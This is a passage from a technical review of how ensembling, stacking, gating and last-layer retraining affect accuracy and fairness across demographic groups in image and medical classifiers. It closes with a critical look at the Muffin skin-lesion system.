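| 20% | 1.7 points | 3.3 points | 4.7 points |
| 40% | 2.5 points | 6.9 points | 10.5 points |
| 100% | 3.0 points | 7.9 points | 13.3 points |

These experiments support diversity as a cause but do not isolate its effect, because the second picture also gives the networks useful information that makes the task easier for that group even without averaging.

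### How both findings can be true

The two teams agree that averaging helps most where the networks differ most. Under the two-class identity, averaging mainly removes errors that come from disagreement, not errors the networks share. It will therefore tend to narrow the gap between groups if the disadvantaged group's extra errors come from disagreement, and to widen it if those errors are mostly shared and the networks disagree more on the *advantaged* group.

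Ko and colleagues compared the networks' best and worst classes, which made the first case likely. Disagreement can be at most twice the average error, so networks that are wrong on 8% of the images in the best classes can disagree on no more than 16% of them. In the worst classes, the networks are wrong half the time, so this bound is 100% and doesn't restrict disagreement. Accuracy usually differs much less between age groups or sexes, so the networks may disagree more on either group.

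A synthetic experiment shows both cases with a spurious feature. For the bachelor's thesis *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) placed handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds, giving each digit its own set, so the networks could learn to identify a digit by its background. Hidayat then tested them with the backgrounds swapped between digits. When each digit had only one or two backgrounds, nearly all predictions followed the background and averaging did not help. With eight backgrounds per digit, the background was harder to memorise and the networks relied on it less consistently. Averaging eight networks then raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4%. With 32 or more backgrounds per digit, a single network was already above 91%, so averaging could add little.

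The size of the effect depended heavily on the training method. The 17-point gain came from networks trained to minimise squared error, while the largest gain with the more common log-likelihood training was 5.3 points. Averaging was also not always the best use of computation. With 16 backgrounds per digit, one larger network was 25 points more accurate than an average of two smaller networks with about the same total number of parameters.

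### Rare groups and difficult groups

A model can serve a group badly because the group is rare in the training data or because the task is harder for that group. Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, varied the two separately. They generated artificial data for healthy and diseased men and women, and made the task harder for women by flipping some of their training labels. With 80% women in the training data and 40% of their labels flipped, the networks served men worse than women. Averaging 20 networks raised overall accuracy from 75.3% to 78.3% and reduced the gap between the sexes from 1.9 points to almost zero. In every artificial setting they tested, averaging narrowed the gap and improved accuracy for both sexes.

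Training on equal numbers of men and women did not always give the fairest result. With 40% of the women's labels flipped, the gap between the groups was 10.6 points smaller when women made up 80% of the training data than when they made up half. The group that was harder to classify needed more examples to reach the same accuracy.

Claucich and colleagues found similar effects in real images. On CelebA, hair colour was harder to predict for men. With 80% men in the training data, averaging raised accuracy by 1.5 points for men and 0.7 for women. On chest X-rays, with 60% women in the training data, women started with lower accuracy but gained enough from averaging to overtake men. The gap was smallest with three networks and grew again as the team added more.

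This partly replicates Ko and colleagues' result for groups of people, but under favourable conditions. Claucich and colleagues balanced the real datasets by sex and label, and they highlighted training mixes that gave both a small gap and good accuracy. They also compared accuracy, whereas Schweighofer and colleagues compared rates of positive predictions, so both results can hold. Claucich and colleagues also measured difficulty indirectly, calling a group harder if a network did worse on it after training on equal numbers from both groups. As they point out, the images of one group might vary more.

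### Separate thresholds for each group

Schweighofer and colleagues tried weighting the members unequally to reduce the gaps that averaging can widen. They tried choosing the weights that worked best on validation data held out from training, and also tried basing each network's weight on how unfair it was. Results varied widely, but on average both methods fell between a single network and the equally weighted ensemble. One likely reason is that unequal weights make the ensemble depend on fewer networks, which loses some of the benefit of averaging.

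Group-specific thresholds, a method published by Hardt and colleagues in 2016, worked better. A two-class classifier normally predicts "positive" when the probability exceeds 0.5. If an ensemble finds 80% of positive cases among men but only 65% among women, lowering the threshold for women to 0.4 would find some of the cases it missed, but would also produce more false positives. The method uses validation data to choose the thresholds that give the highest accuracy while keeping the difference between groups below a chosen limit.

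Averaging makes such thresholds more effective because it improves *calibration*, the match between predicted probabilities and how often the predicted outcome occurs. Single networks gave similar accuracy with any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8, probably because most of their predicted probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold changed few predictions. For the ensembles, each group had a clear best threshold that stayed about the same across training runs.

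For age prediction on FairFace, Schweighofer and colleagues set the limit to the average difference for single networks. The thresholds reduced the statistical parity difference between men and women from 19.4 to 17.6 points, which undid most of the increase from averaging, and accuracy rose slightly to 81.8%. For sex prediction, with a stricter limit of 5 points, the difference between age groups fell from 14.2 points to 5.5, while accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 91.1%. Single networks with the same limit were 89.4% accurate.

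The thresholds worked less well on new data. When the team applied thresholds chosen on FairFace to UTKFace, the same difference fell only from 18.1 to 11.7 points. The method can also make a fair model less fair, because it treats any difference below the limit as acceptable. In one FairFace task, the equal opportunity difference rose from 0.3 to 2.4 points.

### Making each member fair before voting

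Group-specific thresholds require knowing each person's group, which may not be recorded with a photograph or scan. They also require enough validation data from every group. Rystrøm and colleagues designed OxEnsemble for medical datasets where a group may have only a few dozen positive cases.

The method trains 21 classifiers on top of one frozen image network. Each classifier sets aside a different part of the data for adjusting its fairness, so the ensemble can use the same images for both training and adjustment. Each one predicts both the disease and the patient's group from the image, so nobody needs to supply the group. For each classifier, an algorithm then combines these two outputs, choosing the weights that give the highest accuracy while meeting a fairness requirement, such as a minimum *recall* (the share of sick patients that the classifier finds) in every group. The 21 adjusted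 classifiers then take a majority vote.

If the ensemble is competent, as defined in the previous section, on the positive cases in each group, then any minimum recall that every member meets in each group also holds for the vote. For example, if every member finds at least 70% of the sick patients in each group, the vote does too.

Equal recall among the members does not guarantee equal recall in the ensemble. Suppose every member finds 80% of the sick patients in one group and 78% in another. Voting can reduce the share of missed patients by at most the rate at which members disagree on sick patients. If that rate is 20% in the first group, the vote could, within this limit, find every sick patient there and still only 78% in the second, widening the gap from 2 points to 22. Rystrøm and colleagues consider this less worrying than other kinds of unfairness, because the gap grows only when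 some group does better than required.

The members also have to meet the requirement on new patients, not just on the validation data. If their errors are independent, a recall above one half is enough for competence. To be confident of exceeding one half on a test set, a member needs a validation recall of at least

0.5 + ½ *z* √(1/*m* + 1/*n*),

where *m* and *n* are the numbers of positive cases from the group in the validation and test sets, and *z* is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 35 cases in each, the required recall is about 70%. With 100 in each, it is about 62%.

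The 21 classifiers share one image network, so assuming they are independent is doubtful. But the team also measured competence directly on two of their datasets, and found it in the test data whenever they set the minimum recall high enough.

Each method's score is the best accuracy it can reach at a given minimum recall, averaged over minimums from 50% to 100%. OxEnsemble's largest improvement was on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin photographs in which the group with the darkest skin had only 60 positive cases. It scored 67.7% there, compared with 51.3% for a single network, 57.0% for an ordinary ensemble and 58.9% for an ordinary ensemble with group-specific thresholds. On HAM10000, another skin dataset, it scored 71.1%, while both ordinary ensembles scored between 69% and 70%.

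Rystrøm and colleagues tried to equalise recall between racial groups on a glaucoma dataset. OxEnsemble reduced the equal opportunity difference from about 6 points for an ordinary ensemble to less than 5, and lost less than one point of accuracy. With group-specific thresholds, which had worked on FairFace, the difference was more than 11 points. The team argues that setting these thresholds needs more validation data than small medical datasets can provide.

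OxEnsemble was not fairer in every comparison. On Fitzpatrick17k, a single network with a similar fairness adjustment had a violation of 4.8 points, compared with 5.7 for OxEnsemble, although the single network was less accurate. The small groups also make these results uncertain. Each test set contained a quarter of the Fitzpatrick17k data, including about 15 of the 60 positive cases with the darkest skin. The formula above gives a minimum of 20. Repeating the experiment with three different splits reduces this problem but does not remove it.

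### When a protected attribute changes the vote

A vote can also be unfair to an individual. *Improving Fairness with Ensemble Combination* (Bian, 2026) tests for this by changing only a protected attribute, such as the sex recorded in a loan application, and checking whether the prediction changes. The share of people whose prediction changes is the model's *discriminative risk*.

Whether a vote changes depends on its margin, the winning class's share of the votes minus the runner-up's. If the vote is 90% to 10%, the margin is 0.8, and at least 40% of the members would have to change their predictions to overturn it. If it is 55% to 45%, 5% is enough. In general, the share of members that change must be at least half the margin. Bian uses this to prove that

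risk of the vote ≤ (2/*γ*) × average risk of the members + *η*,

where *η* is the share of people for whom the margin is below *γ*. Suppose that the members' average risk is 2% and that 5% of people have a margin below 0.5. The risk of the vote is then at most 4 × 2% + 5% = 13%. Since *γ* cannot exceed 1, this bound is always at least twice the members' average risk, so it can never show that voting makes predictions fairer.

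A second bound replaces the average risk with the share of people for whom two randomly chosen members *both* change their predictions, and multiplies that share by 4/*γ*². If the share is 0.1% in the same example, the risk of the vote is at most 1.6% + 5% = 6.6%. This bound can be lower than the average risk only if close votes are rare and the members seldom change their predictions for the same people. Bian therefore describes the cancellation of biases as less obvious than the cancellation of errors.

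A model with a discriminative risk of zero can still be unfair. For example, a lender's model could ignore an applicant's recorded race but discriminate through a postcode closely associated with race.

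## Learned heads over frozen models

A head learns from labelled examples how to use what the base models produce, whereas averaging and voting apply the same rule to every example, however reliable each base model is. *Stacking* trains a model on the base models' outputs. *Gating* calculates a weight for each base model from the input, so a model can count for more on some images than on others. *Per-example selection* picks a single model for each input. *Last-layer retraining* keeps a network's internal features and trains a new final layer on them.

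| Design | What goes in | Trained part | Training data | Usual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | Base models' outputs | A model that turns these outputs into a prediction | Base-model predictions on unseen examples | Error of the final prediction |
| Gating | The input, plus the base models' outputs or features | A network that sets the weights | Labelled examples, preferably unseen by the base models | Error of the weighted prediction |
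| Per-example selection | The input or its features | A classifier that picks a model | Examples marked with which model was right | Error in the choice of model |
| Last-layer retraining | Features from a frozen network | One linear layer | Held-out examples, often with equal numbers from each group | Error of the prediction, plus a penalty on large weights |

### Stacking and held-out predictions

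*Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992) trains a second model to predict the correct answer from the base models' guesses. Plain averaging is a special case in which the second model ignores its training data, and using whichever base model did best on held-out data is another. Wolpert called the second models in both cases "extraordinarily dumb" and expected better ones to improve the results, perhaps greatly.

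The head has to be trained on the base models' predictions for examples they have not seen. Suppose model A has memorised its training images, so it is right on all of them but on only 80% of new ones, while model B is right on 88% of both. A head trained on those training images would learn to follow A every time and would be 80% accurate on new images, whereas a head trained on unseen images would learn to follow B. If both models have memorised their training images, they never disagree on them, so the head cannot learn which model to follow when they disagree.

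Cross-validation provides suitable predictions without setting any data aside permanently. Ting and Witten (1999), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, used this procedure:

1. Split the training data into ten parts.
2. Train every base model on nine parts and record its predictions on the tenth. Repeat until every example has predictions from models that did not train on it.
3. Train the head on these predictions and the correct labels.
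4. Retrain the base models on all the data, and give the head their predictions on new examples.

This is still standard advice. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) calls it "conventional wisdom" and adapts it to forecasting by always holding out the most recent part of each series, so that no base model trains on the future. A single held-out set also works. *Ensemble Deep Learning Approaches for AI-Altered Video Detection* (2026) used one because the procedure is simpler, although the resulting head is less robust. For downloaded models, a single held-out set is often the only option, because step 2 would require retraining them. It can then be hard to confirm that the held-out examples are new to the models, since many developers do not disclose their training data.

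Ting and Witten stacked a decision tree, a naive Bayes classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier on ten datasets. Their best head was a simple linear model. For each class *c*, it computes

score(*c*) = *a*₁*P*₁(*c*) + *a*₂*P*₂(*c*) + *a*₃*P*₃(*c*),

where *Pₖ*(*c*) is the probability that base model *k* gives to class *c*. The weights have separate values for each class and minimise the squared difference between the score and the correct answer, coded 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The class with the highest score wins.

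On nine of the ten datasets, this head had a lower error rate than the base model that did best in cross-validation, and on the other it tied. The improvement was statistically significant on the four largest. Giving the head only each model's predicted class, without the probabilities, made it worse on seven datasets and better on one. More flexible heads did not help. A decision tree head did worse than the best base model on seven datasets.

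A learned head is most useful when the base models differ greatly in quality. On a vowel-recognition dataset, the three base models had error rates of 2.6%, 22.7% and 51.0%. A majority vote was wrong 13.0% of the time, because the two weaker models could outvote the best one. The linear head, which gave nearly all the weight to the best model, had an error rate of 2.5%.

### The limit of a head that receives only outputs

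A head can choose the better model overall and still serve a small group badly. Consider only the cases where program A calls a skin lesion malignant and program B calls it benign. Suppose 90% of these cases come from younger patients, for whom A is right 80% of the time. The other 10% come from older patients, for whom B is right 80% of the time and A only 20%. Over all these cases, A is right

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%

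of the time. A head that receives only the two predicted classes gets the same input in every one of these cases, so it has to give the same answer. Training it to make as few errors as possible leads it to follow A, which makes it right for 80% of the younger patients but only 20% of the older ones.

Giving both groups equal weight in training does not solve this. A is then right (80% + 20%)/2 = 50% of the time, so the head does no better than chance. If it follows A with probability *q*, its accuracy is 20% + 60% × *q* for younger patients and 80% − 60% × *q* for older ones. These add up to 100%, so the lower of the two cannot exceed 50%. Training only on the group with lower accuracy, as Sheng and colleagues do with their Muffin head, would swap the two accuracies in this example.

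More training data or a larger head would not help, because the two predictions contain no information about which group the patient belongs to. If the head also receives the patient's age, or image features that reveal it, it can use A's prediction for younger patients and B's for older ones, and be right 80% of the time in both groups. The groups don't need to be reweighted, but the training data must include enough older patients. With only five, there is about a 6% chance that A is right on at least three of them and looks like the better model for that group.

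Probabilities can sometimes supply part of the missing information. If A tends to output 0.9 for younger patients and 0.6 for older ones, a head could learn to give A less weight when A's confidence is lower.

### Gating and selecting

A gate avoids the output-only limit by receiving the input itself. Gao, He and Yang (2026), in *Combining pre-trained models via localized model averaging*, combine *M* frozen models as

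*p*(*x*) = *w*₁(*x*)*p*₁(*x*) + … + *w_M*(*x*)*p_M*(*x*),

where a neural network calculates the weights from the input *x*. The weights are positive and sum to one, and the network learns them by minimising the error of the combined prediction. This resembles the "mixture of experts" that Jacobs and colleagues proposed in 1991, except that a mixture of experts trains the gate and the models together.

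Gao and colleagues illustrate the idea with two companies that each fit a straight line to part of the curve *y* = *x*³. One has data only from the left side of the curve and the other only from the right. No fixed average of two straight lines can follow the curve well, but a gate can switch from one line to the other.

The gate's extra flexibility increases error when fixed weights would be enough. In simulations with 100 training examples where equal weights were best, the gate had a mean squared error of 0.38, compared with 0.02 for learned fixed weights and zero for plain averaging. With 900 examples, the gate's error fell to 0.03. Where the best weights varied with the input, the gate's error with 100 examples was 0.36, compared with 6.34 for the best fixed weights it could have learned from the same data.

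In an image experiment, the last layer of each of four networks was trained on all the available images of four classes, such as birds or trucks, but on only 50 images from the other six. Alone, the networks were 31% to 37% accurate over all ten classes. Averaging them equally gave 65%, and the gate did better. This test suits gating unusually well, because each model has a clear speciality. On Chinese rental prices, a gate over random forests did slightly worse than a new random forest trained on the gate's training data. Gates are also not always small. Gao and colleagues combined four toxic-comment classifiers using a gate with the same language-model design as the classifiers.

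On a two-class task, a gate of this kind cannot correct an error that both models make. If both give a malignant lesion a probability below 0.5, every weighted average of the two is also below 0.5. A stacking head is not limited to weighted averages, so it could learn, for example, that lesions to which both models give 0.4 are usually malignant.

Per-example selection is the extreme case in which one model gets all the weight. At best, it matches the perfect chooser, but it can save computation, because only the chosen model has to run if the selector uses the input alone. The selector learns which model to prefer only from examples where exactly one is right. For the two skin-lesion programs, that is 120 of the 1,000 patients, 60 for each program. The small number of such examples may be one reason automatic choosers often recover little of the available gain, as Chen's did.

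### Retraining the last layer

A head trained on the base models' features may be able to correct some of the errors those models share. A typical image network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer adds these up with learned weights to give a score for each class. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that networks that rely on a spurious feature have often learned the right features too, but give them too little weight.

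They showed this with Waterbirds. A network trained on images in which 95% of the birds had the usual background was 73.8% accurate in its worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%. They also trained a network on images with no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the ordinary test images but 94% on the grey ones, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds.

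The network's score for an image was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose positive scores mean "waterbird", and a waterbird on land gets +2 for the bird and −3 for the background. The total is −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. If a new last layer on the same features multiplies the bird's contribution by 1.5 and the background's by 0.1, the total becomes 3 − 0.3 = 2.7, and the image is correctly classified as a waterbird.

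*Deep feature reweighting*, the method that Kirichenko and colleagues built on this finding, works as follows:

1. Train a network in the usual way, then freeze everything except the last layer.
2. From held-out data with group labels, take every example from the smallest group and an equal number at random from each of the others.
3. Discard the old last layer and train a new one on the features of these examples.
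4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times with different random examples, and average the resulting weights.

Equal group sizes remove the reward for using the background. Half of the waterbirds in the new training set are on land, and so are half of the landbirds, so the background no longer helps to predict the label. The new layer minimises

sum of −log(probability of the true class) + *λ* × sum of the absolute weights.

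The second term is a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. This matters because the Waterbirds network has 2,048 features and the balanced set has only about 500 images. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% with the penalty and 87.7% without it.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried taking the balanced examples from the network's own training data. Their four tasks included CivilComments and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. The spurious feature is words such as "never", which are more common in contradictions.

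| Dataset | Worst group, original network | Worst group, retrained on reused data | Worst group, retrained on held-out data | Average accuracy, original → held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 90.2% | 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 80.7% | 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 58.0% | 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

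Average accuracy fell on every dataset, because the background and the other spurious features do help with the common groups.

Held-out data worked better for much the same reason as in stacking, which is that once a network has fitted its training photographs of blond men, the features it extracts from them no longer resemble those it extracts from new ones. The size of the retraining set does not explain the difference on CelebA, since the held-out data contain only 182 blond men and the training data contain 1,387. When Kirichenko and colleagues kept blond men out of the network's training and used them only to retrain the last layer, worst-group accuracy rose from 80.7% to 89.0%.

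The method requires group labels for the retraining examples. LaBonte and colleagues tested balancing only the classes, which doesn't require them. Averaged over the same four datasets, this reached 94% of the worst-group accuracy of full group balancing. It did just as well as group balancing on Waterbirds, but the held-out images there already have equal numbers of both backgrounds within each class. On CelebA, where the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data, worst-group accuracy was 73.7% with class balancing and 87.0% with group balancing. Choosing the retraining examples by disagreement between two models raised the 73.7% to 83.9%.

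LaBonte and colleagues also found that setting aside part of the training data for the last layer can give better worst-group accuracy than using all of it to train the whole network. The improvement was up to 17% with balanced classes in both cases. They could not explain why, since both parts of the data had the same imbalance between groups.

Retraining the last layer can only use information that is still in the features. A Waterbirds network without pretraining on a large general image collection had a worst-group accuracy of 6.9%, and a new last layer raised it only to 53.9%. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that networks may fail to learn the right feature if a much simpler one predicts the label perfectly in training. In other cases, a network computes a useful feature in an early layer and then discards it. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed,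 Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore trained the new classifier on selected features from every layer, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

### Several heads on one network

One frozen network can also support a whole ensemble of heads. To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, train 15 heads that classify by distance. Each head learns one *prototype* per class, a point in the space of the network's features. The closer an image's features are to a class's prototype, the more probable the head considers that class:

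probability of class *c* ∝ exp(−distance to the prototype of *c*).

The ensemble averages the 15 heads' probabilities. Different prototypes for "landbird" are meant to settle near different kinds of landbird images, such as birds in forests and birds over water, even though nobody has labelled these groups.

To and colleagues make the heads differ by training them one after another, each on a different random set of held-out examples with balanced classes. They also add a penalty to the usual classification loss. For each pair of prototypes of the same class, the penalty grows with the absolute value of their inner product, which is zero when the two are perpendicular. Earlier prototypes stay fixed while a new one trains.

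This improved worst-group accuracy on eight of nine datasets without using group labels to train the heads. Worst-group accuracy rose from 77.9% to 94.1% on Waterbirds, from 66.5% to 84.6% on CelebA and from 53.3% to 63.0% on Living17, which tests models on kinds of animals missing from the training data. On CivilComments it fell slightly, from 69.4% to 68.9%. Using group labels raised the CelebA result to 90.3%.

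Having many heads seems to account for only a small part of this improvement. On four datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy was on average 3.7% higher in relative terms with 15 heads than with one, and 25 or 40 heads did no better. Most of the 16-point gain on Waterbirds therefore probably came from replacing the original last layer with one trained on balanced, held-out data. Diversity still helped somewhat. When all heads were trained on the same examples, adding more soon stopped helping, while using different examples and adding the penalty each improved accuracy further. An ensemble of ordinary linear heads did about as well as deep feature reweighting. To and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for why diverse prototypes help the worst group.

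Each extra head takes only about two minutes to train on most datasets. But the heads all use the same features, so none can recover information that the frozen network does not represent.

### Combining large pretrained models

Features from several networks can fill some of these gaps. Recent work often combines *foundation models*, large networks pretrained on broad collections of data for use in many tasks. *Understanding Synergistic Interactions among Pathology Foundation Models via Adaptive Fusion* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines six such models for microscope images of tissue. Its method, AdaFusion, compresses each model's features to the same length. A gate then calculates a weight for every compressed feature based on the image. The head receives the reweighted features side by side rather than averaged, so it can still treat each model's features differently. The gate and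 the head train together on the final task, with a random 20% of the gate's inputs set to zero to make the gate more robust.

Xiao and colleagues tested the method on grading prostate cancer and on predicting whether ovarian cancer would respond to a drug:

| Method | Accuracy, prostate grading | Accuracy, ovarian drug response |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| All features side by side, no gate | 76.0% | 85.6% |
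| Gate that selects three models | 73.1% | 85.2% |
| AdaFusion | 82.1% | 86.9% |

Most of the prostate gain came from the gate, since joining the features without it added less than a point. The ovarian result is much less convincing. On the *AUC*, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, the best single model scored slightly higher than AdaFusion, at 0.913 against 0.910. In a third test, predicting gene activity from tissue images, AdaFusion's predictions had an average correlation of 0.399 with the measured values, compared with 0.387 for the best single model and only 0.276 when three models were selected.

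Xiao and colleagues point out that the ethnicity and gender of the patients in these foundation models' training data are often unknown, but they report only overall averages. A gate trained to minimise average error may not learn the right weights for a group with few examples, even though it receives the image, because errors on that group add little to the average.

Other medical studies have found similarly uneven gains. *FusionFM* (Zou, Goh and colleagues, 2025) combined four foundation models for photographs of the retina, using either a gate over all the models or a router that selects a few. For glaucoma, the best combination beat the best single model by 4% in AUC on one dataset. Combining the models made little difference for diabetic retinopathy, or for diabetes in patients from the same study population. The glaucoma result is uncertain because the test set contained only about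 38 positive images and the comparison uses the best of several combinations. *Information-driven Fusion of Pathology Foundation Models for Enhanced Disease Characterization* (2025) reports that a learned combination beat both majority voting and joined features on kidney, prostate and rectal cancer, but only tied with the best single model on rectal cancer.

*Dead Weights, Live Signals* (2026) connects frozen language models to one another. Small trained matrices translate one model's internal features into a common format and insert them into the next model while it processes the question. The system has 12 billion frozen parameters and 17.6 million trained ones. On three benchmarks, it beat ordinary learned classifiers with the same number of trained parameters by 9.1, 5.2 and 6.7 points. Although the language models' parameters are frozen, the inserted features change what the later models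 compute, so their answers can change. Connecting the models may therefore remove errors they share when run separately, and may also introduce new ones.

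## Muffin, a head trained on disadvantaged groups

A head trained to minimise average error may do poorly on a small group, because that group has little effect on the average. In 2023, Sheng and colleagues instead trained the head of Muffin, a system for diagnosing skin diseases, only on images from disadvantaged groups. They wanted to make diagnosis fairer across patient ages and lesion sites at the same time, because the usual remedies for one kind of unfairness had made the other worse.

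### When fairness on one attribute costs another

The main experiments used ISIC2019, a public collection of skin-lesion images, with eight possible diagnoses. Accuracy differed by about 3 points between men and women, but by up to 36 points between age groups and 45 points between body sites. ResNet-18 was the fairest network across age groups, and DenseNet121 was the fairest across body sites.

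Sheng and colleagues then tried two common remedies on single networks, balancing the training data and changing the loss function. Optimising for fairness by either age or site made the networks less fair by the other. In the example they highlight, unfairness by age fell from 0.38 to 0.30 on a score explained below, while unfairness by site rose from 0.54 to 0.55, an increase so small that it could easily be due to chance.

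A larger study, *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), gives better evidence of such conflicts. It tested eleven methods on five tabular datasets, each with two attributes such as sex and race. On average, improving fairness on one attribute reduced it on the other in 57.5% of the combinations of task, model and fairness measure. The reduction was large and statistically significant in 29.1%.

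One tested method, which changes borderline decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group, shows how this can happen. Many of the borderline cases are non-white men and white women, who each have one advantage and one disadvantage. When the method is applied to sex, it rejects more non-white men and accepts more white women, which widens the gap between races.

But the conflict does not always occur. Depending on the method, fairness on the other attribute fell in 22.5% to 88.3% of cases. It fell in 29.2% of cases for MAAT, which combines separately trained models, some optimised for accuracy and some for fairness. *Enhancing Multi-Attribute Fairness in Healthcare Predictive Modeling* (Wang and Yang, 2025) also found that correcting one attribute can worsen others, and that optimising for several together gave more balanced results.

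Sheng and colleagues turned to combining models because of how two networks, ResNet-18 and a DenseNet121 already optimised for fairness, performed on the disadvantaged body sites. Exactly one of the two was right on 15.93% of those images. Always choosing the right one in those cases would give an accuracy 8 points above the two networks' average. By the paper's figures, that would be higher than either network's accuracy on the *advantaged* sites.

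### How Muffin works

Muffin starts from a pool of trained networks, which it freezes. It then searches for a good combination over 500 episodes:

1. A controller, itself a small neural network, picks base models from the pool and chooses the number, sizes and activation functions of the head's layers.
2. The head trains on images from disadvantaged groups.
3. The system measures the combination's accuracy and unfairness over all groups and turns them into a reward.
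4. The controller's parameters change so that it becomes more likely to make choices that earned high rewards.

The head is a form of stacking, since its only inputs are the base models' outputs, which total 16 numbers for two networks and eight diagnoses. The head that joined MobileNetV3-Small and ResNet-34 had layers of 16, 10, 10 and 8 units. If the 16 units are the inputs, this head has 368 trainable parameters, compared with about 1.5 million in MobileNetV3-Small, so training hundreds of candidates takes little compute. A doctor would not need to enter the patient's age or the lesion's site, but the head can use that information only as far as the base models' outputs reflect it.

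Sheng and colleagues expected the head to matter only where the networks disagreed. The networks rarely disagreed about the advantaged groups, so they left those groups out of training. Each remaining image gets one point for every disadvantaged group it belongs to. For example, an image of a lesion on a disadvantaged site gets 2 points if the patient is also in a disadvantaged age group, and 1 point otherwise. A group's weight is the average number of points per image in that group, and it multiplies the group's squared error during training. If 40 of the 100 images from a disadvantaged site come from disadvantaged age groups, the site's weight is (60 × 1 + 40 × 2)/100 = 1.4.

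With two attributes, these weights lie between 1 and 2. They depend only on how much the groups overlap, so a group gets no extra weight for being small or having low accuracy.

### The unfairness score and the reward

For each attribute, the *unfairness score* adds up how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy *A*:

*U* = |*A*₁ − *A*| + |*A*₂ − *A*| + … + |*A_G* − *A*|.

With two groups, this is the accuracy gap. With more groups, the sum has more terms and tends to be larger. Sheng and colleagues concluded that site was much harder to make fair than age because its scores stayed higher, but they divided patients into nine sites and only six age groups. Their best-known combination scored 0.28 by age and 0.43 by site, which is about 0.05 per group for both.

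The score also measures unfairness for only one attribute at a time, so it can miss unfairness to particular combinations of groups. Suppose younger and older patients have lesions on the face or the back, and all four combinations are equally common. Accuracy is 90% for face lesions in younger patients and back lesions in older patients, but 70% for the other two combinations. Accuracy then averages 80% for each age group and each site, so both unfairness scores are zero. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the combined subgroups.

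Muffin's reward divides overall accuracy by the unfairness score for each attribute and adds the results:

reward = *A*/*U*(age) + *A*/*U*(site).

For MobileNetV3-Small joined to ResNet-34, the reward is 0.8177/0.28 + 0.8177/0.43 = 4.8. Lowering the age score by 0.01 would add 0.11 to the reward, while lowering the site score by the same amount would add only 0.05. An equal reduction therefore raises the reward more for whichever attribute already has the lower score.

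Dividing by unfairness also lets a bad model get a very high reward. A system with 60% accuracy and unfairness scores of 0.10 on both attributes would get 12, and one that was equally inaccurate for every group would get an infinite reward. BiaslessNAS, a later system from the same group, avoids this by subtracting a multiple of the unfairness score from a multiple of accuracy, and by giving any network below a minimum accuracy a reward of −1 (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset*).

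### Results on ISIC2019

The largest improvement came from joining MobileNetV3-Small to ResNet-34. Accuracy rose by 5.6 points, while unfairness fell by 26% by age and 20% by site. The rewards in this table follow from the rounded scores:

| Base models | Accuracy | Unfairness by age | Unfairness by site | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 76.19% | 0.38 | 0.54 | 3.4 |
| MobileNetV3-Small + ResNet-34 | 81.77% | 0.28 | 0.43 | 4.8 |
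| ShuffleNetV2 | 77.21% | 0.36 | 0.45 | 3.9 |
| ShuffleNetV2 + DenseNet121 | 80.55% | 0.29 | 0.44 | 4.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 81.28% | 0.26 | 0.43 | 5.0 |
| ResNet-18 + DenseNet121 | 82.10% | 0.24 | 0.39 | 5.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 81.83% | 0.31 | 0.36 | 4.9 |
| DenseNet121 + DenseNet201 | 81.93% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 5.5 |

Accuracy rose much less for the stronger networks, by 0.8 points for ResNet-18 and 0.1 for DenseNet121. Using three or four base models instead of two greatly increased the number of parameters but left the reward about the same. A single network with a conventional fairness remedy reached 83.31% accuracy, higher than any Muffin combination in the table.

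### Was it the head or the partner?

Sheng and colleagues measure each gain in the table against the first base model, which overstates the benefit of combining when the second model is stronger. DenseNet121 alone was 1.3 points more accurate than its combination with ShuffleNetV2. It was also much fairer by site and only slightly less fair by age. It therefore earns a higher reward by Muffin's own measure, and anyone able to run both networks would have done better by that measure to use DenseNet121 alone.

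The same may be true of the headline result, because the comparison does not include ResNet-34 alone. The group's earlier paper, *The Larger The Fairer?* (2022), observed that larger networks are typically fairer. In Sheng and colleagues' 2024 experiments, on a different mix of skin images, ResNet-34 was 1.1 points more accurate than the small network MobileNetV2, and its gap between light and dark skin was 15.8 points instead of 22.6. Much of the improvement over MobileNetV3-Small could therefore come from adding a better network. DenseNet121 alone matches the reward of the headline combination to within rounding.

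Two other combinations give better evidence for Muffin. The combination of ResNet-18 and DenseNet121 was more accurate and fairer by age than either network alone, although DenseNet121 alone was fairer by site. A version called Muffin-Site, which combines ResNet-50 and MobileNetV3-Large, reached the lowest unfairness by site, 0.29, with an accuracy of 81.24%. Sheng and colleagues found that it was slightly more accurate than its better member on the advantaged sites, and that the improvement was larger on the disadvantaged ones.

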